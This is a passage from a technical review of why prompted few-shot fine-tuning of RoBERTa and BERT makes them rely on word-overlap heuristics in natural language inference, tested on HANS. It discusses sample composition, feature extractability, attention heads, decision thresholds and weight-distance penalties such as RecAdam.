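Prompted RoBERTa-large fell from 64.7% zero-shot accuracy on the comparisons to 50.1%, about chance, after training on 512 SNLI examples per label. Every entailment in the test repeats the premise word for word, so a model could get a perfect score by checking whether the two sentences are identical, without working out who is more cheerful. The zero-shot score may therefore reflect only some sensitivity to exact repetition, but the fine-tuned model no longer benefits from even this easy clue.

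The table gives the main results for all three datasets, including those for classifier-head fine-tuning. The QQP and PAWS figures are F1 scores and the others are accuracies in percent.

| Training data | Test | Prompt, zero-shot | Prompt, K = 512 | Classifier head, K = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | MNLI | 51.1 | 84.3 | 81.4 |
| MNLI | HANS | 62.6 | 54.8 | 52.6 |
| SNLI | SNLI | 49.7 | 88.1 | 86.5 |
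| SNLI | Scramble Test | 64.7 | 50.1 | 49.8 |
| QQP | QQP | 35.4 | 82.1 | 80.9 |
| QQP | PAWS | 51.8 | 29.6 | 26.8 |

The model with a classifier head starts at chance on HANS, so it has no early accuracy to lose. Utama and colleagues found that its predictions were still close to random at the smallest training sizes and that results varied widely between samples, for example at K = 64. By K = 512, it scores 52.6% on HANS, only 2.2 points below the prompted model. The prompted model started 12.6 points above chance, so it has lost most of the advantage the prompt gave it. It still scores higher on all six tests, but its lead on the Scramble Test is only 0.3 points, and both methods are at chance there.

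### A nearly complete heuristic with 16 examples per label

Kavumba and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with the Yes/Maybe/No prompt, but only at K = 16. They trained models on MNLI and on SNLI, with three random seeds for each, and tested them on HANS. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over the three runs.

| Training data | Part of HANS | Entailments | Non-entailments |
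|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Lexical overlap | 99.0 ± 0.4 | 9.3 ± 2.9 |
| MNLI | Subsequence | 99.6 ± 0.1 | 3.9 ± 0.3 |
| MNLI | Constituent | 97.4 ± 1.0 | 8.9 ± 2.2 |
| SNLI | Lexical overlap | 87.8 ± 8.4 | 57.0 ± 17.8 |
| SNLI | Subsequence | 90.9 ± 7.1 | 20.6 ± 10.2 |
| SNLI | Constituent | 95.3 ± 3.9 | 17.6 ± 15.9 |

The models trained on 48 MNLI examples averaged 98.7% on the entailments and 7.4% on the non-entailments, so they followed the heuristics almost completely. They did worst on the subsequence non-entailments, at 3.9%. Their overall accuracy was about 53%, lower than the 54.8% that Utama and colleagues measured with 32 times as many examples.

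After training on 48 SNLI examples, the models averaged 91.3% on entailment pairs and 31.7% on non-entailment pairs. They also leaned strongly towards "entailment", but they gave that answer 23 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong. This gap was 6 points for the models trained on MNLI and 25 points for the zero-shot model of Utama and colleagues. Most of the 23-point gap comes from the lexical overlap part of HANS. The runs differed widely, with a standard deviation of 17.8 points on the lexical overlap non-entailments, so the exact figures mean little. Training on SNLI also does not seem to preserve the model's sensitivity to word order for long, since it scored 50.1% on the Scramble Test at K = 512.

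Kavumba and colleagues then shuffled the words within the HANS sentences and retested the same models. For example, "The president was advised by the doctor" became "The doctor by the president advised was", with the hypothesis "The doctor the president advised". Shuffling removes the meaning but keeps the shared words, so it gives a fairly direct measure of how often overlap alone leads the models to predict "entailment". The models trained on MNLI labelled about 91% of the shuffled pairs "entailment", and those trained on SNLI about 80%.

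The researchers conclude that the models hardly use the meaning of the sentences. That fits the models trained on MNLI, whose accuracy on the non-entailments was about as low with the words in order as shuffled. The conclusion is too strong for the models trained on SNLI. Shuffling the words lowered their accuracy on the lexical overlap non-entailments from 57.0% to 16.7%, so they must have been using word order to reject many of these pairs.

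The same study varied the number of training examples on another task, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA). A COPA question gives a premise such as "I tipped the bottle" and asks which of two sentences is the more likely effect. Kavumba and colleagues shuffled the words of the answer choices and found that models could still pick the right one 78% of the time, which suggests that superficial cues give many answers away. They then split the test questions into those that most of these models had solved, which they treated as having cues, and the rest. As the training set grew from 8 to 100 examples, accuracy rose from 83.0% to 87.9% on the questions with cues and stayed at about 55% on those without, where guessing would score 50%. The comparison is a little unfair because the split may also have put the harder questions in the group without cues. Unlike on HANS, the models also had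 little accuracy to lose on those questions.

For NLI, the two studies differ on how quickly the heuristic appears. Utama and colleagues describe a gradual decline in HANS accuracy as K increases, with the heuristic only partly in place at K = 16, whereas Kavumba and colleagues find it almost fully in place at K = 16. Both used RoBERTa-large, MNLI and a learning rate of 0.00001, so smaller differences between the studies must explain the discrepancy.

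Both studies use the same template, but formatting details may differ. Kavumba and colleagues print "yes" and "maybe" in lower case, which RoBERTa would treat as different words from "Yes" and "Maybe", though this may only be a typo in the paper. Small changes to a template can affect accuracy slightly. On SNLI with K = 16, Gao and colleagues measured 77.2% with the usual template, 76.2% with a period instead of the question mark, and 74.9% without the comma. They did not test these variants on HANS, where the effect could be larger or smaller.

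The length of training may also differ. Kavumba and colleagues took their settings from Gao and colleagues, who trained for 1,000 steps, checked accuracy every 100 steps on a development set the same size as the training set, and kept the best version of the model. With 48 examples and eight per step, 1,000 steps is about 167 passes through the data. Utama and colleagues do not state the length of their main runs, but they found in separate runs that more passes made little difference. Keeping the version with the best MNLI accuracy could also affect HANS accuracy, since that version may not be the best one on HANS.

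Scoring is another possible cause. Utama and colleagues used the summing rule, but Kavumba and colleagues do not describe how they reduced three labels to two. If they used the top-label rule, its lower threshold for "entailment" could make the heuristic look stronger. The size of this effect depends on how confident the models were after 48 examples, which neither study reports.

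## Why more training examples strengthen the heuristics

Utama and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning fits the weights too closely to a small dataset with "very few to no counter-examples" to the heuristics. That is plausible, but the decline could also come from the number of weight updates instead of the number of examples. Their explanation also leaves unclear why a lack of contradicting examples should matter after only 48 training pairs, and whether the model loses its knowledge of syntax or only stops using it.

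### More examples or more updates

With a fixed number of epochs (passes through the training set), a larger training set also means more updates to the weights. To separate the effect of more examples from that of more updates, Utama and colleagues kept the training set the same at each size and varied the number of epochs, from 10 to 50 at K = 32 and from 1 to 9 at K = 512. At both sizes, accuracy on the HANS non-entailments dropped immediately and then changed little with further training. They conclude that the heuristic depends more on the number of examples than on the number of updates.

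More training examples probably strengthen the heuristics even when the number of updates is the same. Each update uses eight examples, so one epoch at K = 512 (1,536 pairs) takes 192 updates, as do 16 epochs at K = 32 (96 pairs). In the main runs, HANS accuracy is higher at K = 32 than at K = 512. Extra epochs change it little at either size, so the K = 32 model should still be more accurate on HANS when both models have had 192 updates.

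However, the shortest run at K = 32 already includes 120 updates, so the experiment skips most of the period in which accuracy falls. The number of updates is also a poor measure of how much the model changes. As the probability of the right label word rises from 0.11 to 0.99, the derivative of the loss with respect to its score shrinks from −0.89 to −0.01. A model trained for 50 passes over the same 96 pairs soon fits them, so most of its later updates are tiny. With 1,536 different pairs, the errors last longer and the weights may move further. The experiment therefore rules out the simple idea that longer training causes the decline, but it does not show whether the cause is the information in the extra examples or the larger change they may make to the weights.

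### How many contradicting pairs a small sample contains

MNLI has few pairs that contradict the heuristics, and a small sample has almost none. The table shows McCoy and colleagues' counts for the 392,702 training pairs and the number expected in a random sample with balanced labels. The counts are nested, so the lexical overlap rows include the pairs in the rows below.

| Heuristic | Type of pair | All of MNLI | Expected at K = 512 | Expected at K = 16 |
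|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Supporting | 2,158 | 8.4 | 0.26 |
| Lexical overlap | Contradicting | 261 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| Subsequence | Supporting | 1,274 | 5.0 | 0.16 |
| Subsequence | Contradicting | 72 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Constituent | Supporting | 1,004 | 3.9 | 0.12 |
| Constituent | Contradicting | 58 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

Even the few contradicting pairs may not teach the model much about syntax. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". McCoy and colleagues point out that a model could get these right by answering "contradiction" whenever a negation disappears, which is another shortcut. Without these 133 pairs, a K = 512 sample contains an average of 0.5 contradicting pairs, and about 60% of such samples contain none.

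At K = 512, the model typically sees eight or nine complete-overlap pairs, nearly all of them entailments, which could plausibly teach it the heuristic. Such pairs could not teach it the heuristic at K = 16, because about three in four sampled training sets of that size contain none. Yet Kavumba and colleagues found the heuristic almost fully in place at K = 16, so something in the ordinary training pairs, which share only some of their words, must already encourage it.

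### Partial overlap

One possible explanation is that entailment becomes gradually more common as word overlap increases. Every training pair would then provide a little evidence for the heuristic. Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing machine-learned representations*, looked for this pattern in SNLI by ranking its pairs by the share of words that overlap. The table gives the percentage of each label.

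| SNLI pairs | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33.4 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 10,000 with most overlap | 39.5 | 35.7 | 24.8 |
| 1,000 with most overlap | 50.8 | 40.7 | 8.5 |

In SNLI, the share of entailments rises with overlap, but so does the share of neutral pairs. High overlap is therefore strong evidence against contradiction but only moderate evidence for entailment. About half of the 1,000 pairs with the highest overlap are entailments. This could be one reason models trained on 48 SNLI pairs followed the heuristic less consistently than models trained on 48 MNLI pairs.

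The SNLI figures only partly solve the small-sample problem, because the top 10,000 pairs are less than 2% of the corpus, and a K = 16 sample would contain about one of them. The relation between overlap and entailment must also hold for more typical pairs. *XNLIeu* (2024) offers some evidence that it does. In this Basque translation of XNLI, a multilingual dataset modeled on MNLI, entailed hypotheses have the highest overlap with their premises. In a separate set written originally in Basque, contradictions overlap with the premise about as much as entailments do, so the relation is not a general property of language.

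The instructions given to writers also affect how well overlap predicts the label. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) compares a baseline procedure with two alternatives, one based on similar sentences and one on translation. Overlap predicted the label much better in the data from the two alternatives, so it may be a fairly weak but still usable clue in data from the usual procedure.

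A weak clue can have a large effect on HANS because HANS pairs have much more word overlap than typical training pairs. As an invented example, suppose half the words overlap in a typical training pair, and fine-tuning teaches the model to add 0.3 to the score of Yes for every 10 percentage points of overlap above 50%. The score of Yes then stays the same for a typical training pair but rises by 1.5 for a HANS pair, which has complete overlap. If Yes, Maybe and No would otherwise have equal scores, this raises the probability of Yes from 33% to 69%.

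In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) measured how models respond to different amounts of word overlap. They fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on all of MNLI and tested them on SNLI pairs, grouped by the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the groups.

| Overlap | BERT, entailments | BERT, non-entailments | RoBERTa, entailments | RoBERTa, non-entailments |
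|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99.7 | 13.3 | 99.7 | 17.6 |
| 80% to below 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
| 40% to below 60% | 74.2 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| Above 0%, below 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 | 68.6 | 96.0 |
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 | 77.2 | 93.6 |

Accuracy on the entailment examples falls as word overlap decreases. Rajaee and colleagues call this the reverse bias, a tendency to answer "non-entailment" when few words match. Some of the fall is probably because entailments with few shared words are harder to recognize, as they require knowledge of synonyms and of the world.

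BERT's accuracy on the non-entailments falls from 83.0% in the second row to 13.3% in the first, which is too sharp a drop for a small bonus per shared word to explain. Mislabelled SNLI pairs may exaggerate it, since the researchers note that rare groups like this one contain some noise. The models in the table were trained on all of MNLI, including more than 2,000 complete-overlap entailments, so they had enough data to learn a separate rule for complete overlap. A model trained on 48 pairs can hardly have learned such a rule from its training data. It probably relies on the gradual relation between overlap and entailment, or on something it already associates with repeated sentences.

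### Balancing the sample

If the relation between overlap and label in the sample caused the heuristic, removing that relation should remove the heuristic. Rajaee and colleagues tested this by repeating the few-shot experiment on BERT with the yes/maybe/no prompt. They drew both ordinary samples and balanced ones, in which complete, high, low and zero overlap were equally common for each label. The table gives accuracy on HANS in percent, averaged over three runs for the trained models.

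| K | Ordinary sample, entailments | Ordinary sample, non-entailments | Balanced sample, entailments | Balanced sample, non-entailments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 57.5 | 53.1 | – | – |
| 16 | 73.2 | 34.4 | 95.6 | 9.3 |
| 32 | 98.3 | 3.3 | 82.2 | 21.5 |
| 64 | 99.4 | 1.1 | 69.8 | 35.1 |
| 128 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 95.7 | 7.7 |
| 256 | 98.1 | 3.3 | 84.9 | 17.5 |
| 512 | 100 | 0.1 | 86.8 | 15.8 |

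Before fine-tuning, BERT is about equally accurate on the two halves of HANS, so it doesn't strongly prefer either answer on high-overlap pairs. Rajaee and colleagues reasonably conclude that the bias does not come from pretraining. With ordinary samples, BERT follows the heuristic almost completely by K = 32. This shift is much faster than the gradual decline Utama and colleagues describe for RoBERTa-large, which also started with more ability than BERT.

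Balancing the samples only partly solves the problem. From K = 32 upwards, accuracy on the non-entailments averages about 20% with balanced samples and below 2% with ordinary ones. Results vary widely between runs, with standard deviations of up to 21.5 points, and at K = 16 accuracy is lower with balanced samples.

BERT also learned less about the task from balanced samples, reaching 53.2% accuracy on MNLI at K = 512 compared with 61.4% with ordinary samples. But learning less cannot fully explain the weaker bias, because with ordinary samples at K = 128, BERT had about the same MNLI accuracy (52.7%) and got almost no non-entailments right.

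The heuristic therefore does not depend entirely on how word overlap relates to the label in the sample. This may be because balancing exact word matches leaves other kinds of similarity unbalanced. An entailed hypothesis usually stays on the topic of its premise even when it uses different words, while a neutral or contradictory one often introduces something new. A model that learned to answer Yes when the hypothesis introduces nothing new would still fail on HANS.

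### Adding contradicting pairs

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, changed the training data in a more targeted way. They considered two hypotheses for why BERT fails on HANS after training on all of MNLI. Either BERT's pretrained representations lack the necessary syntactic information, or they contain it but little in MNLI indicates that the task requires it. If the second hypothesis is correct, a few examples of one construction should be enough to reduce the failures, and the benefit should extend to other constructions.

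In the most effective method, the researchers used a hypothesis from MNLI as the new premise and swapped its subject and object to make the new hypothesis. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" does not entail "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to the MNLI training set and trained 15 models with each amount. With 1,215 pairs, accuracy on the lexical overlap non-entailments rose from 28% to 73%. MNLI accuracy stayed at 84%, but accuracy on the overlap entailments fell.

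On the HANS pairs with swapped subject and object, accuracy was 53% with 101 added pairs and 100% with 405. This is not very surprising, since the added pairs show the same construction with other words. Constructions absent from the added pairs provide better evidence. With the largest set, accuracy rose from 41% to 89% on pairs with a prepositional phrase, and from 2% to 50% on pairs like "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary". The models could hardly have learned these constructions from the swapped sentences, so they must already have had some information about them. Adding pairs with shuffled words and random labels did not help, so the models did not simply learn to rely less on shared words.

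Passive sentences were an exception, with only 13% accuracy after adding 1,215 swapped pairs. Adding passive sentences instead resulted in even lower accuracy on them (1%). Min and colleagues suggest that BERT may not have learned a usable representation of the passive during pretraining.

Contradicting pairs are thus effective in training on all of MNLI, even in small numbers, but other pairs can help too. Rajaee and colleagues also tested an earlier method that trains a model further on about 66,000 MNLI pairs that a simple bag-of-words model never learned or had forgotten. This raised BERT's accuracy on the HANS non-entailments from 29.3% to 55.9%. Without the 782 of these pairs that were non-entailments with complete overlap, accuracy still reached 50.3%. Pairs that are hard for a word-based model seem to push BERT towards using more than words, even when they do not directly contradict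 the heuristic.

Neither experiment used prompts and small samples. Adding 405 pairs to MNLI is proportionally like adding about two to a K = 512 sample, which might do very little. The balanced few-shot samples contained many more pairs that contradicted the heuristic, and BERT still had a strong bias. But those were ordinary MNLI pairs, and in many of them a missing negation explains the label, whereas when the subject and object are swapped, word order is the only clue.

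### Easy features and hard ones

Without counterexamples, a model can fit the training data using either word overlap or meaning, but this does not explain why it uses overlap. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, propose that the choice depends on how easily the model can extract each feature from its pretrained representations and how much evidence the training data contain against the misleading feature.

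They measured extractability by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's values to someone who already has the inputs. The method trains a classifier on growing portions of the data. If the classifier learns the feature quickly and accurately, few bits are needed. For a target feature t, which always gives the right label, and a spurious feature s, which usually does, the relative extractability of the target is MDL(s)/MDL(t). A low ratio means the target is much harder to extract than the spurious feature. The evidence against s is the share of training examples in which s occurs without t.

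In an artificial task, a small network classified sequences of ten numbers, and the spurious feature was the presence of a 2. When the target was the presence of a 1, which is just as easy to detect, the network stopped relying on the 2 once 0.1% of the training examples had a 2 without a 1. When the target was that the first and last numbers are equal, which is much harder to detect (the ratio was about 0.001), the network kept relying on the 2 even when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

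Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained models to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, using 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the target feature is that the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature is that the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both. If "wound" becomes "wounds", only the spurious feature remains. For each pair, they found the lowest share of these spurious-only examples at which the model became almost perfect. The easier the target was to extract relative to the spurious feature, the fewer of these examples the model needed. The rank correlation between relative extractability and the required share was −0.82 for BERT and −0.74 for RoBERTa. They note that these correlations do not establish that extractability causes the difference.

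Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, found a similar pattern when they trained GPT-2 with rewards instead of labels. The model had to write positive text if the prompt contained a target feature and negative text otherwise. The hardest target required 50% of the training data to be contradicting examples, while an easier one required 1%. The preference for easy features is therefore not specific to classification or cross-entropy loss.

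Word overlap is presumably easy for a masked language model to extract, because a repeated word is often a good guess for a hidden one. Entailment is much harder to extract because it depends on syntax, word meaning and knowledge of the world. Only about 11% of the complete-overlap pairs in MNLI contradict the heuristic, and these pairs make up less than 0.1% of the training set. The theory predicts that the model will adopt the heuristic under these conditions, but this is an extrapolation because the experiments did not include NLI.

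The theory also does not directly explain the effect of K. A larger random sample contains more contradicting pairs, but their share stays the same on average. The extra examples may strengthen whatever preference the model already has, because each one rewards the easy feature again. That would fit the rough pattern in BERT, where the heuristic appeared early and then plateaued.

*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested RoBERTa's preferences more directly. The researchers paired four linguistic features with five surface features to make 20 classification tasks. In one task, every sentence labeled 1 has a main verb ending in "-ing" and has "the" before "a", so the model can learn either rule. Test sentences that fit only one of the rules then show which one it learned. The researchers scored the result from −1 (the model always follows the surface rule)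 to 1 (it always follows the linguistic rule).

"Learning Which Features Matter" pretrained 12 RoBERTa models on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the public RoBERTa-base, which had seen about 30 billion. Most models could learn the linguistic features when the task was unambiguous, even after little pretraining, but they needed far more text to prefer those features over surface ones. Only RoBERTa-base showed a fairly consistent preference for the linguistic rules, and even it often chose the surface rule. The models pretrained on 1 billion words mostly followed surface rules until between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training examples contradicted them. Those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%.

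RoBERTa-base usually ignored sentence length and the presence of "the", but it strongly preferred capitalization to the linguistic features, so its preference depends on which features are paired. None of the tasks compares two sentences, so they don't test how the model weighs word overlap. Warstadt and colleagues expect high-level features like those in NLI to need more pretraining than the ones they tested. Their results could help explain why RoBERTa-large, which had more pretraining than BERT, adopts the heuristic more slowly, but the two models also differ in size.

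### Attention heads that match repeated words

The competition between easy and hard features suggests that a model might contain two separate mechanisms, one for the heuristic and one for syntax. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, looked for them in a BERT model they had fine-tuned on MNLI. BERT-base has 144 attention heads, components that pass information between positions in the text. The researchers searched for small sets of heads that could reproduce the whole model's predictions on MNLI when they replaced the output of every other head with its average. They repeated the search with 12 random seeds.

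Versions of the model with about half of it removed stayed within about 3 points of the full model's MNLI accuracy but differed widely on HANS. Their accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2% on non-entailments with "if", such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not entail "The actor ran". Versions with 70% removed still scored 74% to 76% on MNLI, but almost all of them failed on the HANS non-entailments. A model can therefore do quite well on MNLI with a small set of heads that follow the heuristics.

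Nine heads were present in every one of these reduced models, and Bhaskar and colleagues call them the heuristic core. Four of them mainly link words that occur in both sentences, which a model would need to do to detect overlap. All nine also appeared in an earlier version of the model, saved just before it began to improve on HANS.

Most of the heads that link repeated words do more than serve the heuristic, since removing them made the model less accurate on HANS. Removing one head in the fourth layer lowered accuracy on non-entailments with swapped subject and object from 86.7% to 45.4%. Removing three heads together lowered it to 3.6%, while MNLI accuracy fell only from 83.3% to 80.4%. The model needs to match "doctor" in the premise with "doctor" in the hypothesis before it can check whether the doctor has the same role in both. Other heads appear to do this check using the output of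 the core.

This suggests that heads linking repeated words may exist before fine-tuning, and that a few examples may be enough to connect their output to the word Yes. Using the roles of the words would require more connections, which would rarely improve predictions on the examples. Bhaskar and colleagues found eight heads in a model trained on QQP, five of which were also in the MNLI core. They therefore raise the possibility that the heads predate fine-tuning, but leave the question to future work.

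The account is still speculative for the prompted model. The researchers trained BERT on all of MNLI, long enough for its HANS accuracy to rise again late in training, and found similar results for RoBERTa and GPT-2. They did not examine a model fine-tuned on a few hundred prompted examples, and such a model may never develop the additional heads.

### A shifted decision threshold

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate people's ability to detect something from their readiness to say "yes". It can also be used here to estimate how much of the fall in accuracy a lower decision threshold alone could explain.

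Suppose the model computes a single number for each HANS pair, the strength of its evidence for entailment, and answers "entailment" when the number exceeds a threshold c. Suppose also that these numbers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for non-entailments and on d′ for entailments. Then d′ measures how well the model separates the two groups, and

accuracy on entailments = Φ(d′ − c)

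accuracy on non-entailments = Φ(c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With d′ = 0.64 and a neutral threshold halfway between the two centers (c = 0.32), both accuracies are about 62.6%, the same as the overall zero-shot score of RoBERTa-large. The table shows what happens when only the threshold moves.

| Threshold c | Entailments | Non-entailments | Overall |
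|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 62.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| −1.09 | 96% | 14% | 54.8% |
| −1.28 | 97% | 10% | 53.6% |

Moving the threshold until accuracy on the non-entailments is 10% gives an overall accuracy of 53.6%, close to the 54.8% measured at K = 512. If the model had lost all ability to separate entailments from non-entailments, d′ would be 0 and overall accuracy would be 50% at any threshold.

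This calculation is only an illustration because it starts from an assumed zero-shot split. The neutral threshold gives the highest accuracy possible for a given d′. If the model's threshold was not neutral before training, its d′ must have been higher than 0.64, and some of the fall would be a real loss.

In published results, the models that Kavumba and colleagues trained on 48 MNLI pairs correctly labeled 98.7% of the entailments and 7.4% of the non-entailments, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.77. By this rough measure, they distinguished entailments from non-entailments at least as well as the untrained model did with a neutral threshold.

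Rajaee and colleagues report BERT's accuracy on entailments and non-entailments separately, before and after training. The zero-shot accuracies of 57.5% and 53.1% correspond to a d′ of about 0.27. At K = 16, BERT gets 34.4% of the non-entailments right. If only the threshold had moved and d′ had stayed the same, accuracy on the entailments should be about 75%, and it was 73.2%. At K = 32, the same calculation gives 98.2%, and the actual figure was 98.3%.

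The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because near 100%, small differences in accuracy correspond to large differences in d′. If the models of Kavumba and colleagues had got 97% of the entailments right instead of 98.7%, their d′ would be 0.43 instead of 0.77. d′ also assumes two bell curves, which is doubtful for a test with 30 templates, since a model may solve one template reliably and fail completely on another. At K = 512, Utama and colleagues measured between 49.9% and 50.1% on HANS for RoBERTa-base and both BERT models. A model that answers "entailment" to practically everything will score about 50%, regardless of what syntactic information it encodes.

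A better test would be the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random entailment gets stronger evidence for entailment than a random non-entailment does. A d′ of 0.64 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.67. If fine-tuning only moved the threshold, the AUC should stay the same, and if it destroyed the ability to tell the two apart, the AUC should fall towards 0.5. Computing the AUC requires only the label-word probabilities, which the experiments already produce.

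A shifted threshold is also not a rival to the heuristic. A general preference for Yes would make the model worse on MNLI, where two thirds of the pairs are not entailments, but its MNLI accuracy rises. The shift must therefore be specific to pairs like those in HANS. A simple formula for this is

evidence for entailment = m + b × overlap

where m is the evidence from the meaning of the sentences and b is the weight of shared words. Overlap is complete in every HANS pair, so a larger b raises the evidence for all of them by the same amount, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold. On this view, fine-tuning teaches the model a large b, and m may remain intact but too weak to change the answer.

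### Erased or unused knowledge

Utama and colleagues treat the decline as catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an earlier ability when it learns from new data. Most of the other evidence suggests that at least part of the knowledge is still there but unused. Min and colleagues restored much of BERT's sensitivity to word order with a few hundred examples of one construction, which would be hard to explain if BERT had to learn syntax again. For passives, the knowledge may never have been available, in which case fine-tuning could not have erased it.

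The experiments on easy and hard features are compatible with fine-tuning either erasing the harder feature or leaving it intact but unused. Lovering and colleagues measured how easily a model can extract a feature before fine-tuning, and Warstadt and colleagues compared models with different pretraining. A model that relies on an easy feature can still retain the harder one, but nothing in the loss preserves a feature the model no longer uses, so continued training could gradually overwrite it. If Bhaskar and colleagues are right about the attention heads that link repeated words, fine-tuning builds on pretrained mechanisms, and the heuristic would be the part of a correct comparison that the model learns first.

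Even an AUC of 0.5 would not prove that the knowledge is gone, since the inner layers might still represent who did what to whom without affecting the label words. A stricter test would train the fine-tuned model and the original pretrained model on the same few pairs that contradict the heuristic. If the fine-tuned model learned from them just as quickly, the knowledge would have survived, and a different threshold for high-overlap pairs or a few well-chosen examples might be enough to make the model use it again. If the knowledge is lost, the fix has to be applied during fine-tuning, by limiting how far the weights can move.

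## Penalizing distance from the pretrained weights

If fine-tuning destroys knowledge from pretraining, a model that stays closer to its pretrained weights should keep more of it. Utama and colleagues tested this by adding to the training loss a penalty that grows with the squared distance from those weights. With 512 examples per label, the penalty raised accuracy on HANS from 54.8% to 60.2% and lowered accuracy on MNLI from 84.3% to 82.7%. Within HANS, accuracy rose on the non-entailments but fell on the entailments, so the overall gain could reflect better discrimination, a higher threshold for answering "entailment", or both.

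### Catastrophic forgetting and elastic weight consolidation

Catastrophic forgetting happens because a network stores what it has learned in one shared set of weights. Training on a new task changes those weights to lower the loss on the new examples, and that loss doesn't count errors on the old task. Training on both tasks at once avoids the problem but is rarely practical for a pretrained language model. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Recall and Learn* that the pretraining text is often unavailable or too large to reuse.

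Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method from 2017, replaces the old loss with an estimate of how much that loss would rise if the weights changed. Let θ* be the pretrained weights and θ the current ones. If pretraining ended at a minimum of its loss, the slope there is zero, and close to the minimum the loss looks like a bowl:

old loss ≈ constant + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)

The matrix H describes how steeply the bowl curves in each direction. It has one entry for every pair of weights, which for the 355 million weights of RoBERTa-large is more than 10¹⁷ entries. EWC therefore keeps only one number per weight, an estimate called the Fisher information:

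penalty = (N/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here N is the number of examples from the old task. Fᵢ is the average squared derivative of the log probability of an old example with respect to weight i, so it is large for weights that strongly affect the old predictions. If Fᵢ is 100 times as large for one weight as for another, moving the first by 0.01 adds as much to the penalty as moving the second by 0.1. Training on the new task can therefore change the second weight fairly freely, while the first stays close to its old value.

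### RecAdam's simpler penalty

Computing the Fisher values still requires examples from the old task. Chen and colleagues removed this requirement by assuming that the Fisher value does not depend on the weight, so that a single constant can replace all of them. The penalty becomes

(γ/2) Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

and needs only a copy of the pretrained weights. They built it into Adam, the usual optimizer for fine-tuning, and called the result RecAdam.

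This assumption is strong, since some weights surely matter more than others. In the example above, the plain penalty is 100 times as large for the change of 0.1 as for the change of 0.01, even though the larger change does no more harm. The penalty also restrains every change, including those the new task needs, rather than targeting syntax or word overlap.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base with a classifier head on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. The median score over five runs, averaged across the tasks, rose from 83.2 with ordinary fine-tuning to 84.3 with RecAdam. The gain was larger on the four tasks with fewer than 10,000 training examples (77.0 to 78.7) than on MNLI (84.8 to 85.3). These scores are in-distribution, so they show that the penalty can help a model learn from limited data, but not that it weakens a heuristic.

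By default, they started from random weights and let the penalty pull the model towards the pretrained ones. This averaged 78.7 on the four small tasks, compared with 78.3 from a pretrained start. Utama and colleagues presumably started from the pretrained weights, because a few-shot run would be too short for the penalty to pull random weights close to them.

### The loss and its schedule

Utama and colleagues call their version regularized fine-tuning (rFT). Its loss is

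L = α × cross-entropy + (1 − α) × (λ/2) × Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

with λ = 5,000. The mixing weight α rises during training along an S-shaped curve:

α(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

where t is the step number, k is 0.01, and t₀ is 60% of the total number of steps. Early in training, the penalty counts for more. Later, the cross-entropy does.

A coefficient of 5,000 looks very large. If each of the 355 million weights moved by 0.00001, the learning rate, the unscaled penalty would be about 89, compared with a cross-entropy of 1.1 for a model that guesses evenly among the three labels. A method that actually minimized this loss would barely change the pretrained weights.

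RecAdam does not quite minimize it. Adam rescales the gradient of the cross-entropy so that each weight moves by up to roughly one learning rate per step, however small its gradient is. Chen and colleagues apply the pull towards the pretrained weights separately, without this rescaling, so that it acts equally on all weights. If the learning rate scales the pull, each step removes 0.00001 × 5,000 = 5% of a weight's distance from its pretrained value, multiplied by 1 − α. (The published algorithm omits the learning rate from this term, but with a coefficient of 5,000 the weights would then fly apart, so the software presumably includes it.)

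The schedule depends on the number of steps, and k is the same for every training set, so going from α = 0.1 to α = 0.9 always takes about 440 steps, which is longer than an entire run at small K. Utama and colleagues do not state the length of their main runs, so the table assumes ten epochs with eight examples per step. The last column estimates how far a weight ends up from its pretrained value, as a share of the distance it would move in an unpenalized run of the same length. It assumes a constant learning rate and a weight that Adam pushes in the same direction at every step.

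| K | Steps | α at the start | α at the end | Distance relative to unpenalized run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 60 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 27% |
| 32 | 120 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 18% |
| 64 | 240 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 14% |
| 128 | 480 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 14% |
| 256 | 960 | 0.003 | 0.98 | 19% |
| 512 | 1,920 | 0.00001 | 0.9995 | 28% |

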